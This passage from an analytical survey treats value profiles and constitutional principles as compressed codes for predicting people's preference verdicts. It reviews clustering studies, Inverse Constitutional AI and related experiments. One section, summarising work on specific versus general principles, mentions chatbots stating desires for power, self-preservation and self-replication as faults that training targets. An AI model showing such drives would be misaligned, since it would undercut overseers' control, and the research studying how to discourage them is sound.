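On toxicity in chatbot conversations and on political opinion, one bit was enough for more than half of the information, and three bits did at least as well as a profile written for the individual. In their main text, Sorensen and colleagues give 51% for two profiles on OpinionQA, but their full results give 56%, and the log losses beside it agree with the higher figure. They also write that clustering preserved at least 20% on hate speech and ValuePrism. That is true of four or eight profiles, but two profiles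 preserved nothing on either dataset. Even with eight, accuracy on ValuePrism was 65.8%, compared with 77.3% for individual profiles and 59.2% for no information at all. (The two small datasets are again too noisy to use: PRISM's share fell from 131% with two profiles to 5% with eight.)

On DICES, a shared profile predicted people better than one written for them. One likely reason is that Gemini wrote each individual profile without testing it on the decoder, whereas the clustering tries every shared profile on the rater's known ratings and keeps the one that predicts them best. The decoder is also trained on each of the eight shared profiles with about ten raters instead of one, so it has a better chance of learning which ratings a profile implies. With only 80 test raters, the margins of error just overlap, and the true advantage could be small. On OpinionQA, the difference between 77%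 and 74% is well within the margin of error.

A single bit also saves far more than the textbook formula for independent verdicts would allow. OpinionQA's raters each answered about 73 questions, and the experimenters held back about half of the answers. If a person's answers were independent, one bit naming the person's profile could save at most one bit across all the held-back answers, or 0.03 bits per answer. The two shared profiles saved 0.13 bits per answer. On DICES, with about 200 held-back ratings per person, the limit would be 0.005 bits per rating, and two profiles saved 0.09.

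The total saving can exceed one bit because the same fact about a person helps predict many answers. Knowing that someone is conservative improves the predictions about both guns and taxes. The decoder predicts each answer separately, so it benefits every time. If it could use the earlier answers, it would soon infer the person's group, and being given the group's name would save no more than one bit overall.

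### Types, scales and dimensions

A steeper early rise in the score as profiles are added suggests that people differ in fewer ways. If raters differed in only one yes-or-no respect, the first bit would capture all of the differences between them. If they differed in ten unrelated and equally important respects, each bit could capture one of them, so eight profiles, or three bits, would capture roughly 30% of the differences.

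Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in DICES and OpinionQA may fall into one of very few "modes" of agreement. The two DICES profiles differ mainly in overall sensitivity. One includes "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and "Narrow definition of toxicity", while the other begins with "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". In OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the algorithm had no demographic data.

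The curve could also be steep if people did not fall into distinct types. Suppose raters differ only in their sensitivity to toxicity, and their sensitivities form a bell curve. Dividing the bell curve into two, four or eight bands, with one value for each band, can keep 64%, 88% or 97% of its variance. When a trait has only a small effect on each rating, predictive information is roughly proportional to the variance kept. The DICES scores of 60%, 88% and 93% are close to these figures, so a single scale explains them about as well as separate groups do. Two unrelated scales of equal importance would give roughly 32%, 64% and 76%. The match with a single scale is only suggestive, because the DICES percentages are relative to sixteen demonstrations, not to everything one could know about a rater.

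OpinionQA has a different curve. The first bit gave 56% and the next two together added only 21 points, which is consistent with one large political division and smaller disagreements that cut across it. Two profiles gave 0.127 bits per rating, about as much as the rater's stated ideology, and four gave 0.157.

On DICES, the best demographic grouping, by country, gave 0.003 bits per rating, compared with 0.092 for two shared profiles. The four-profile groups cut across every demographic category. Sorensen (2025) calls the clusters "far more predictive" than demographic groupings of the same size in his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*. That fits the toxicity results, but on political opinion the advantage of four profiles over ideology is about a fifth.

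ValuePrism is at the other extreme. Its "raters" are single values, rights and duties, and identifying each of the 4,500 would take about 12 bits. Three bits, a quarter of that, preserved 23% of the information, about what one would expect if every bit preserved the same amount. Sorensen and colleagues had expected such a varied collection of values to be hard to categorise. The slow rise in preserved information is therefore weak evidence about how many dimensions actual people differ on.

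### Whether better groups exist

Sorensen and colleagues also suggest that scores on hate speech and ValuePrism may be low because their method failed to find the best groups. They add that this is hard to distinguish from a real difference in the number of dimensions. The algorithm can only choose among 100 existing profiles, which in ValuePrism come from about 2% of the raters, and its greedy search may settle on a poor combination.

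The results for two profiles support this explanation, at least in part. The information in a division into four groups is the sum of each group's contribution, which is its share of the raters multiplied by the bits per rating that a decoder saves by using that group's pattern of answers instead of the whole population's. At least one group contributes a quarter of the total or more. If the other three are merged, an ideal decoder still saves as much on that group, and it does no worse on everyone else than it would with no information. So the best division into two groups always keeps at least a quarter of the information that a division into four keeps.

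For hate speech, where four profiles preserved 37%, some division into two should therefore preserve at least 9%, and for ValuePrism at least 5%. The measured scores were −5% and zero. The raters cannot be the cause of the shortfall, so apart from noise it must come from the available profiles, the search or the training of the decoder. The low scores are thus poor evidence that eight groups could never match individual profiles on these datasets, though that may still be true.

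Researchers can also form groups without using profiles as candidates. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group ratings by how similar the raters' reasons are, by an expert classification of values, or by the raters' social and cultural background. They then train a predictor with a separate learned representation for each group. Grouping by reasons could bring together people who condemn the same comment on the same grounds, a similarity that a score based only on ratings might not reflect.

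### The cost of the list and of the assignment

One bit is enough to pick a profile only because the decoder already has the list. The two DICES profiles are 56 and 40 words long, and the list of eight comes to about 430 words. At four bits a word, the rate assumed earlier for Irene's principles, the eight profiles take about 1,700 bits. Divided among DICES's 160 raters, that is 11 bits each, several times the number needed to identify a profile on the list. Among 10,000 raters, it would be less than 0.2 bits each. But describing Irene alone would require writing out a whole profile. The one-bit figure measures how much information it takes to tell her apart from other people, not how complicated her moral outlook is.

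The lists are also longer than they have to be. Both profiles in the DICES list of two put intention ahead of impact, as do five in the list of eight. In the list of two, the shared line cannot help the decoder tell the groups apart, although it may well describe most of the people in them. The political profiles are harder to judge because the appendix repeats the toxicity profiles under the OpinionQA heading, apparently by mistake, and the main text quotes only a phrase or two, such as "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade".

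The bit count also leaves out the ratings the encoder needs to choose a profile. It used about 200 known ratings per person on DICES, 36 on OpinionQA and 21 on hate speech, though the random split left a few raters with only two. Two ratings of "toxic" or "not toxic" have only four possible combinations, so for a given pair of comments they can lead to at most four of the eight profiles. Irene could do without these ratings by reading the list and picking the profile that sounds most like her, but nobody in the experiment chose their own. Sorensen and colleagues leave it to future work to study how well people feel such profiles represent them.

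## Inverse Constitutional AI: accuracy against the number of principles

Sorensen and colleagues limited how many profiles a population could share. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, limit the number of principles in a single list. Their starting point is constitutional AI, a training method in which people write a short "constitution" of principles and a language model uses it to judge chatbot answers. The inverse problem is to recover a constitution from judgments that already exist:

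maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all lists c of at most n principles.

Here p_o stands for the recorded choices and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes after reading the list c. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two match. This is the distortion-rate problem from the first section, with the number of principles as the rate, the error rate as the distortion and M as the decoder.

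These datasets record people's choices between two answers to the same request, nearly always from chatbots, and none was built to record moral verdicts. The request may be about a recipe, a joke or abortion. Most of the datasets also pool many people's choices, so a list of principles usually describes a group rather than one person like Irene. The studies matter here because they vary the number of principles and count the errors.

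### From choices to principles

Findeis and colleagues build the list in five steps:

1. Generation. A language model reads one comparison at a time, knowing which answer the person chose, and proposes several rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. One of the two default prompts asks specifically for bad traits, because a single prompt rarely produced both good and bad ones.
2. Clustering. An algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
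3. Subsampling. The program keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. Testing. The language model applies each remaining rule to every comparison, and votes for one of the two answers or marks the rule as not relevant.
5. Filtering. The program drops rules that do not help, and rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the others by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

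The decoder then reads the finished list of principles with each comparison and picks an answer. It is instructed to choose at random if none of them applies.

Testing and filtering mattered most. When the experimenters skipped both and drew principles at random from the clusters, agreement fell from 87% to 52% on an artificial dataset and from 66% to 41% on a human one with reversed labels. A language model can always suggest a reason for a choice, but many such reasons don't correctly predict other choices.

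The 10% cut-off favours broad principles over narrow ones. Suppose seven of Irene's hundred cases concern animals, and her line about animals gets all seven right. Its net score is 7. A vague rule that applies to all hundred cases and gets 53 right has a net score of 6. The ranking alone would put the animal line first, but the filter deletes it before ranking because it applies to only 7% of cases. Findeis and colleagues use the cut-off to avoid overly specific principles that do not generalise, which is sensible for data from a crowd. Applied to one person, it removes convictions that apply to few cases, however firm they are and however well they predict.

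### Three known rules and two real users

The first curve of accuracy against list length comes from artificial data. The experimenters made 30 pairs of short texts from three arbitrary rules, with ten pairs for each: a preference for cats over dogs, for one T-shirt colour over another, and for lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote and applied the lists. These are averages over six runs:

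| Principles allowed | Agreement with the 30 choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 90% |

The returns diminish as rate-distortion theory predicts, but the curve lies well below the best possible one. One perfect rule would settle a third of the pairs, and guessing on the rest would bring accuracy to 67%. Three perfect rules would reach 100%. The encoder used five or more lines to convey three rules because it wasted some. One list includes a line about humorous interactions between pets and owners, which is unrelated to the hidden rule about cats. The same 30 pairs were used to write and score the lists, so even the 90% is not a held-out result.

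The paper gives the colour rule as green over blue, but the best five-line list favours blue and still reached 97%. If the labels had favoured green, a decoder following that list would have got most of the ten T-shirt pairs wrong, so the labels must have favoured blue. A reader could notice this from the list without looking at any of the pairs.

On human data, the benefit of a list depends on what the decoder would have chosen without it. AlpacaEval is a set of 648 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues took the majority choice as the verdict, wrote lists of five principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, agreed with 72.6% of the verdicts when it picked the better answer without a list, and with 68.5% when it followed one. Its own choices already matched most of the verdicts, and the list probably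 made it give less weight to considerations that the five principles leave out.

The experimenters then reversed every label, so that the "preferred" answer was the one people had rejected. GPT-4o's agreement with the labels dropped to 26.9% without a list of principles, and a list raised it to 66.4%. A one-bit code telling the decoder to reverse each of GPT-4o's usual choices does better, with 72.3% agreement.

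The experiment closest to compressing one person's verdicts used two anonymous users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots. Findeis and colleagues picked users with different preferences, one with twelve recorded choices and the other with nine, and wrote three principles for each. Because there were so few choices, they held none back for testing, and they describe their aim as explaining the existing choices, not predicting new ones.

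| Verdicts matched, on average | User with 12 choices | User with 9 choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a list | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| With the user's own list | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| With the other user's list | 10.0 | 7.2 |

A personal list therefore gained 1.2 verdicts for one user and half a verdict for the other, on the same choices the encoder had been given. This is poor compression. GPT-4o got two of the first user's twelve choices wrong, and there are 66 possible pairs, so about 6 bits would identify both errors. The best list for this user has 15 words after the stock opening "Select the response that", or 60 bits at four bits a word. One of its principles favors an answer that "avoids unrelated commentary on exercise perceptions", which seems to describe a single comparison. The result shows that a language model can write a list that fits one person's choices better than another's, but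 not that three principles predict what either person would choose next.

Two further lists described groups of people in PRISM, an international dataset of chatbot conversations. The first group's list raised agreement from 58% to 77%, and nearly all of its principles favour concise answers. The second group's list raised agreement only from 57% to 61%, and its principles were more varied. This difference does not show that the first group has simpler preferences, because the experimenters had selected only comparisons in which that group chose an answer by one particular model, Mistral-7b, so any rule that favoured Mistral's style would score well. These lists, too, were scored on the data they came from.

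### The curve on real preferences

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of principles, using human choices and larger lists of principles. They used six language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with each of three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), for 18 combinations. AlpacaEval supplied 520 comparisons for training and 128 for testing, and the other two datasets each supplied 800 for training and 400 for testing.

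The decoder for this experiment is a majority vote. A language model applies each principle to a comparison separately, and the answer with more votes wins. To build a list, a program starts with no principles and repeatedly adds the candidate that gives the highest majority-vote accuracy on the training comparisons, until the list is full. Because each candidate is scored together with the principles already chosen, the procedure favours principles that correct one another's mistakes. Ranking candidates by their individual scores tends to produce several versions of the same idea.

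Accuracy changed little beyond 20 to 30 principles, and the main tests used 30. With fewer principles, the results were noisy for some datasets and models but fairly stable on average, so the curve is much flatter than the one for three artificial rules. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell beyond 20 to 30 principles because the later ones were weaker and could outweigh the better ones.

A theoretical rate-distortion curve never gets worse as the code grows, so the fall in accuracy has to come from the decoder. Suppose three principles apply to every case and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. If we add two independent principles that are each right 52% of the time, the majority of the five is right only 73% of the time. The weak principles contain a little information, but the vote gives them the same weight as the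 strong ones. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right would give each weak principle about a tenth of the influence of a strong one. The weak principles could then never overturn a majority of the strong ones, and accuracy would stay at 78%.

Under Xu and colleagues' condition of optional ignorance, extra information will not make predictions worse, because the decoder can ignore it. A majority vote over a fixed list of principles cannot ignore any of them, so it lacks this guarantee. Similarly, adding a true but weak principle to Irene's list could make her harder to predict if the reader gave every principle the same weight.

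### Principles that fit only the training data

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five decoders over the 18 combinations. "Original" refers to principles generated by Findeis and colleagues' method, and "ICAI+" to a refined encoder that Clifford and colleagues introduce. Priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies to the case. The two tree methods learn from the training data how to combine the votes.

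| Decoder | Original, training | Original, test | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 66.4 | 64.5 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 65.2 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| Many small trees | 68.8 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| One decision tree | 63.2 | 58.0 | 67.2 | 62.3 |

With the original principles, majority vote has the highest training accuracy, 69.5%, but its accuracy falls to 60.7% on held-out comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, so nearly half of its training gain over guessing disappears. The language-model judge's accuracy falls by only about two percentage points.

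Part of the overfitting comes from the way the program selects principles. It tries up to a hundred candidates at each of thirty steps, and some will improve the training score by luck. A separate comparison, where the figures run about a point higher, tested this greedy selection against a simple ranking by net score. Greedy selection was more accurate on the training data, 70.5% to 66.8%, but slightly less accurate on the test data, 61.5% to 62.7%.

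The principles themselves account for much of the rest. Clifford and colleagues report how many comparisons each principle covers and its accuracy on those. Averaged over all the combinations, an original principle covered 14% of the training comparisons and was right on 71% of those, but its accuracy on test comparisons was 60%. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek's model on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the 520 training comparisons, or about two, and was right on both. One printed list includes a principle that favours "more specific hashtags", which can settle very few comparisons.

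In 16 of the 18 combinations, the median principle covers less than a tenth of the training data, so these lists cannot have passed the original 10% filter. The comparison therefore tests the original way of generating principles but not the original way of choosing among them, and the full method might well have overfitted less. However, the same cut-off would delete both Irene's line about animals and the line about hashtags. With few verdicts, an encoder cannot reliably tell a rare conviction from a coincidence.

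The principle that applies to the most choices may also not be the most accurate one. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate rules on 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena. A rule that favours overly long answers applied to 97% of the choices and was right on 57% of those, while a rule that favours numbered lists applied to 46% and was right on 62%. If a decoder guesses wherever a rule does not apply, the length rule has the higher overall accuracy, at 56.9% against 55.6%. Under log loss with calibrated probabilities, the list rule does better, saving 0.020 bits per choice against 0.014.

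Coverage and accuracy are measured for each principle on its own, so they don't show what it adds to the rest of the list. A principle with broad coverage and high accuracy can be redundant, while one with lower scores can be valuable if it is right where the others are wrong. Better scores for individual principles therefore may not improve the whole list's predictions much.

### Accuracy through longer principles

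ICAI+ changes only the encoder. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training comparisons and discards any that applies to less than 2% or 4% of them or has an accuracy below about 55%. If accuracy is between about 55% and 65%, a language model receives examples the principle got right and examples it got wrong, then rewrites the principle to correct the failures without losing the successes. The model's instructions suggest adding conditions or exceptions.

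Many of the rewritten principles therefore contain exceptions. One favours an answer that "provides the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Another favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Each exception makes a principle longer without increasing the number of principles.

With 30 principles in both cases, the accuracy of majority vote on test data rose from 60.7% to 64.6%. It rose in 16 of the 18 combinations, and both exceptions involved GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. Because the predictions started close to guessing, this gain nearly doubled the information in them, from 0.033 to 0.062 bits per comparison, assuming evenly split choices and symmetrical errors.

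The gain came with longer principles. Clifford and colleagues print ten principles from each method for AlpacaEval. The original ten have 90 words and the refined ten have 166. Without the opening that every principle shares, the counts are 50 and 126. The two sets appear to be the same size on a graph with the number of principles on its horizontal axis, although the refined set has two and a half times as much distinctive text. Irene's semicolon illustrated the same problem with counting principles, but here the extra words add new content.

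The original method probably could not have matched this by using the extra words for additional principles, because its accuracy had already levelled off by 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena longer lists did worse. In this setting, extra words seem to help more when they expand existing principles than when they add new ones. This is unconfirmed, since nobody plotted accuracy against the total number of words.

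ICAI+ also filters out poor candidate principles, which could improve the results without any rewriting. To separate the two effects, the experimenters compared lists of ten rewritten principles with lists of ten that had passed the filter unchanged. The rewritten principles predicted significantly better, even though ICAI+ rewrites only principles with middling accuracy. The improvement is consistent with their wider coverage. The average rewritten principle applied to about half of the comparisons, up from about 15%, and its accuracy fell only from 66% in training to 62% on test data.

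However, some of the added words don't change a principle's meaning. One refined principle requires accurate instructions "unless correctness of the instructions is itself the primary focus", in which case the reader should "prioritize accuracy", so the exception repeats the rule. An encoder limited only in the number of principles is not penalized for keeping such a clause.

### The decoder as part of the code

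A list of principles does not include instructions for combining them. If one principle favours detail and another favours brevity, the reader has to decide which matters more. Clifford and colleagues therefore treat a list and its decoder as a single system and measure how much the predictions change when they keep the list and replace the decoder.

With the original principles, the language-model judge and majority vote picked the same answer in 73.4% of test comparisons. With the refined principles, they agreed in 78.4%. The averages also reveal who was right. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's choice, so their agreement and their accuracies together fix all four shares:

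| Share of test comparisons | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 54% |
| Only the judge right | 15% | 11% |
| Only majority vote right | 11% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 24% | 24% |

Refinement turned some of the disagreements into cases that both decoders got right, but the share that both got wrong did not change. Those comparisons may involve considerations missing from every list, or choices the same person would not repeat, and the data are not enough to tell which.

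The judge's advantage over majority vote is also hard to attribute to the principles. A language model given a vague or irrelevant list can still judge answers without relying on it, and its choices often match the majority's. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that some of the accuracy comes from the judge rather than the list, but their tables don't show how much because they include no judge without principles. GPT-4o reached 68.0% on AlpacaEval with 30 refined principles, compared with 72.6% without any principles in the earlier test by Findeis and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the prompts and test sets differ, but it gives no sign that the list helped. The list's predictive information, in the sense used in the section on value profiles, could be zero or negative on AlpacaEval.

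Repeating a principle adds no information, but it can still change how a decoder responds. When Findeis and colleagues stopped removing duplicate principles, agreement with the reversed AlpacaEval labels rose from 66% to 70%. The repetition may have helped GPT-4o act against its usual preferences.

The rule for combining principles also takes space to state, and how much depends on the language used to express it. "The majority wins" is short in English, but a decision tree, which checks one vote at a time and branches on the result, needs far more space for the same rule. Clifford and colleagues prove that with an odd number d of principles that all apply, an exact tree has at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints.

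To prove this, call the two answers A and B. The path to any endpoint that predicts A must include at least (d+1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could all go to B and give B the majority. That leaves at most (d−1)/2 votes unchecked, so each such endpoint covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns of votes. A wins in 2^(d−1) patterns, half of the total, so the tree needs at least 2^(d−1) ÷ 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints.

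For 31 principles, that is 32,768 endpoints. A priority rule, which goes down the list and follows the first principle that applies, needs only 63. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to rely on a few leading principles, which may explain why the single tree did worse than majority vote in the table. If Irene decides by adding up many small considerations, a reader who looks for one overriding principle will need a very long description of her.

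### The same words read by different models

Before the votes are combined, a model has to determine what each principle implies for the case. To test whether models do this consistently, Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 original principles. Pairs of models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both models applied a principle, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured.

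Some of this disagreement is noise within each model. When a model was given the same principles twice, it gave the same answer on only 80.5% of the votes, although the experimenters had set it to always give its most probable answer. The gap between 80.5% and the 72.2% agreement between models is better evidence than the total disagreement that the models interpret the principles differently. With refined principles, agreement between models rose only to 73.0%.

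The weaker models account for most of the difference. GPT-5.4-nano agreed with the others on only 65% to 67% of the votes. Any two of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 78% to 80%, about as often as a model agreed with itself. Capable models may interpret most principles the same way even if small ones do not, but this is only suggestive because the margin of error for each pair is 7 to 10 points.

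A decoder must be able to act on the principles as well as read them the way their writer did. On the reversed AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o reached 66% with lists it had written, while GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 39% with the same lists. Findeis and colleagues also gave their best list for this task to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o scored 70% with it, and the Claude models scored 59% and 60%. Both Claude models had scored well below 50% without the list, so a good part of its meaning carried over to another company's models, though not all of it.

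### Unlike lists with like scores

Two lists of principles can predict about equally well and have almost nothing in common. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method on PRISM with DeepSeek's model and with GPT-4o mini. When each model judged by its own list, held-out accuracy was 65.7% for DeepSeek's model and 66.0% for GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek's principles include attention to personal relationships and understanding of the user's concern. GPT-4o mini's include practical advice on managing cash flow and a preference for answers that avoid "mentioning previous recipe failures".

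The experimenters picked this pair because the scores matched, but the match depends on the decoder. Under majority vote, DeepSeek's list reached 65.2% and GPT-4o mini's 60.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance, or the lists may be less equivalent than the judges' scores suggested. Many of the printed principles apply to few conversations. Where none applied, both judges could have fallen back on similar general preferences and reached similar scores whatever the lists contained.

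Even so, we should expect many different lists to fit the same verdicts. Suppose lying and taking away someone's choice always occur together in Irene's hundred cases. "Lying is wrong" and "taking away a person's choice is wrong" then give the same predictions, so no score can distinguish them. Their predictions differ in the sweater case, where the grandson lies without depriving his grandmother of any choice. Held-out cases from the same collection would not help, since lies and lost choices go together in those as well. The encoder would need cases designed to separate the two principles.

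Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method. A principle that reproduces someone's choices may not be the reason for them, and they warn that people could pick whichever explanation of a group's preferences suits a prejudice. Any of several equally accurate lists will do for prediction, as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but which list is used matters a good deal to Irene if the list is supposed to state what she believes.

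### How much of the signal a few features recover

An accuracy of 65% may be low because the lists are poor or because people's choices are hard to predict by any means. A fair yardstick is a model that has no need to be readable. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, provide one for seven datasets, which include PRISM and Chatbot Arena. (One of the seven consists of Reddit comments instead of chatbot answers.)

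Their encoder turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's, instead of asking a language model to guess the reasons for a preference. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active in any one comparison. A language model looks at pairs with high values of a feature and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A logistic regression then learns how much each feature raises or lowers the odds that people prefer an answer.

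Movva and colleagues score the predictions by AUC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comparison in which the first answer won than to one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The 32 features averaged 0.672, and a language model fine-tuned on the same choices averaged 0.766. By the paper's calculation, the features recovered 67% of the fine-tuned model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement available from the full lists of numbers behind the features. A larger set of features barely improved the predictions and was more repetitive.

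*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies a related method to six datasets and reports a similar pattern. According to its abstract, five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal. Both results fit the flat curve that Clifford and colleagues found, in which the first few principles provide most of the achievable accuracy. They also suggest that short lists only partly explain the low accuracy, since even the fine-tuned model was far from perfect.

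The 67% comes from a regression that uses the numerical values of 32 features, which their verbal descriptions capture only in part. The regression also weights each feature, which neither a flat list nor a majority vote does. Someone given only the 32 descriptions would probably predict less well.

The choice of cases limits what any of these encoders can find, because a dataset can reveal a preference only if the two answers differ in the relevant respect. In PRISM, which draws its answers from 21 models, many of the features concern tone and whether the chatbot engages with the question. In another dataset, where one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, the features are more often about content, such as environmental concern, even though the people in both datasets received the same instructions. If none of Irene's hundred cases involved an animal, no encoder could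 find her view of animals, however many principles it could use.

Pooling different people's choices also limits how accurately one list of principles can predict them. If 60% of users always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer one, the best single list predicts 60% of the pooled choices, although one extra bit per user, recording which length they prefer, would make every choice predictable. Actual preferences conflict in this way at least between datasets. Chatbot Arena's users were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that refused the request, while in a dataset Anthropic collected, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to be chosen.

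Movva and colleagues therefore also learn separate weights for individual people over a shared set of features. The principles stay the same for everyone, so only their relative importance has to be encoded for each person. On the Community Alignment dataset, a few examples from each person were enough to improve predictions of that person's held-out choices.

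## Length and generality: one broad principle or many specific ones

Counting principles gives a rule about hashtags the same weight as a rule about honesty, although the honesty rule covers far more cases. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares two extremes, a set of principles targeting five particular faults in a chatbot and a set based only on what is best for humanity.

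### Twenty specific principles and one broad idea

The five faults are stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. Each has four principles, such as "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for power and control?" A typical line from the broad set is "Which of these responses indicates a preference for avoiding any harm to humanity?" The cleanest comparison in the paper has three steps:

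1. A language model writes about 99,000 questions that probe for the five faults, and a chatbot gives two answers to each.
2. Another model, with 175 billion parameters, reads the question, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
3. A preference model learns from these labels to score answers. It never reads the principles.

The researchers labelled the same questions and answers with each set of principles, so any difference between the two preference models comes from the principles or from chance. The labelling model is the decoder. The researchers wrote the principles to describe how they wanted a chatbot to behave, not to summarise any person's verdicts. The main score is the share of test questions on which the preference model ranks the answer marked "harmless" above the one marked "risky".

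The broad "principle" is nine wordings of one idea. They total 163 words, compared with 267 for the twenty specific principles, but a broad wording averages 18 words and a specific one 13. The labelling model saw only one at a time, so it read slightly more text when it applied the broad idea. The comparison is therefore about generality much more than length. The experimenters also made the specific principles easier to apply by matching each question to the principles for its fault. A decoder given all twenty at once would have to work out which ones were relevant.

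On nine test sets close to the five faults, the specific principles did a little better on average, though the broad principle did nearly as well on some. The broad principle did worst on insistence on identity, where it favoured the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this fault is more weakly connected to the good of humanity. The researchers had a particular view of how a chatbot should talk about itself that a reader told only to care about humanity could not easily have worked out.

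The order reversed on 500 comparisons of more conventionally harmful answers, where the broad principle did better than the specific ones. When the researchers also used a wider range of questions, it even beat a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Broad coverage helped because principles about power and self-replication hardly apply to an insult. However, the test included only comparisons on which four crowdworkers agreed, so it left out the cases that divide people, which would show how an individual differs from the majority.

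Scores on the nine test sets also depended on model size, rising sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the broad principle seemed effective on them only at the larger size. The same large model supplied the labels throughout, and the smaller preference models failed to learn the pattern in those labels, so we can't infer that smaller models misread "good for humanity". The smaller preference models trained on specific principles had similar difficulty.

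### Knowledge the decoder already has

A dozen words can settle thousands of comparisons if the decoder already knows most of what they refer to. One of the specific principles is to choose the answer most consistent with "Parfit's views on identity". The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity matters less than people suppose. A model trained on text about his work can use the phrase to recall a long argument, but the phrase is useless to a reader who has never heard of him. "Good for humanity" similarly relies on the decoder's knowledge of ordinary moral opinion.

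This leaves the decoder to interpret the phrase. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, since the interpretation will depend on culture and probably vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model may lean towards perspectives better represented in its training data, and that this leaning is hard to detect before anyone uses the model.

Like "Cruelty is wrong", an instruction to do what is best for humanity adds little if the decoder already answers as most people would. This is a problem for Irene, who doesn't share ordinary moral opinion. Omar, Lena and Ravi would also get the same instruction. When everyone has the same code Z, I(X;Z|C) is zero, because Z carries no information about which person gave the verdict.

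Worse, the broad idea can lead to wrong predictions. If a drug trial would injure dogs but help many patients, a decoder relying on the idea of humanity may well predict "permissible". Irene could say "wrong", because she holds that hurting an animal is as bad as hurting a person.

A broad principle carries personal information when different people would choose different ones, such as "do what is best for humanity" and "obey scripture". Giving the decoder Irene's principle could then change its predictions for many cases, as a shared profile could. But the principle would not show where her judgments differ from those of others who chose it.

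We can test how personal a code is by giving the decoder another person's code. *Less Is Personal* (2026) includes this test on six personalisation tasks, with profiles made of records from a user's history. On a scale where the right user's profile scores 100, a random other user's profile scored 98.5 and a similar user's scored 99.1. Most of the measured quality did not depend on whose records the model read.

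*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (Ju, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to train its encoder. A language model is given a user's profile and has to pick out that user's held-out records from other people's. It is then given a held-out record and has to pick out the user's profile. The reward combines both tasks because the first alone would not penalise generic profiles that fit many users, and the second alone would not penalise peculiar ones that describe no actual behaviour.

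Even so, an encoder trained on such rewards soon learns to pad profiles with general statements that make any record look plausible. Ju and colleagues therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that is zero up to a chosen length and then grows exponentially. Without it, a longer profile could score better while containing less information about the particular person.

### The best possible tradeoff for a fixed model

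The linear program that Nagle and colleagues use to find the best compressor works as follows. Write t for the original text, p(t) for how often it occurs, and q(m|t) for the probability that the compressor replaces it with the shorter text m. Let d(t,m) be the average distortion when the model answers from m. The lowest distortion at relative length R is then

D*(R) = the minimum over q of Σ p(t) q(m|t) d(t,m),

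subject to Σ p(t) q(m|t) × length(m)/length(t) ≤ R,

where the probabilities q(m|t) for each original add up to one. The model is fixed, so every d(t,m) is a number that one can measure in advance. Both sums are linear in q, which makes this a linear program.

For realistic texts the program has too many unknowns to solve directly, but an equivalent form is much easier:

D*(R) = the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of {−λR + Σ p(t) × min over m of [d(t,m) + λ × length(m)/length(t)]}.

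Here λ is the penalty for each unit of length. When λ is fixed, the choices for different originals no longer affect one another.

The same calculation works for sets of principles. Suppose we know the error rates of lists of different lengths for Irene and Omar. For simplicity, this example penalizes the number of words rather than relative length.

| Words in the list | Error rate for Irene | Error rate for Omar |
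|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 20% | 12% |
| 20 | 18% | 12% |
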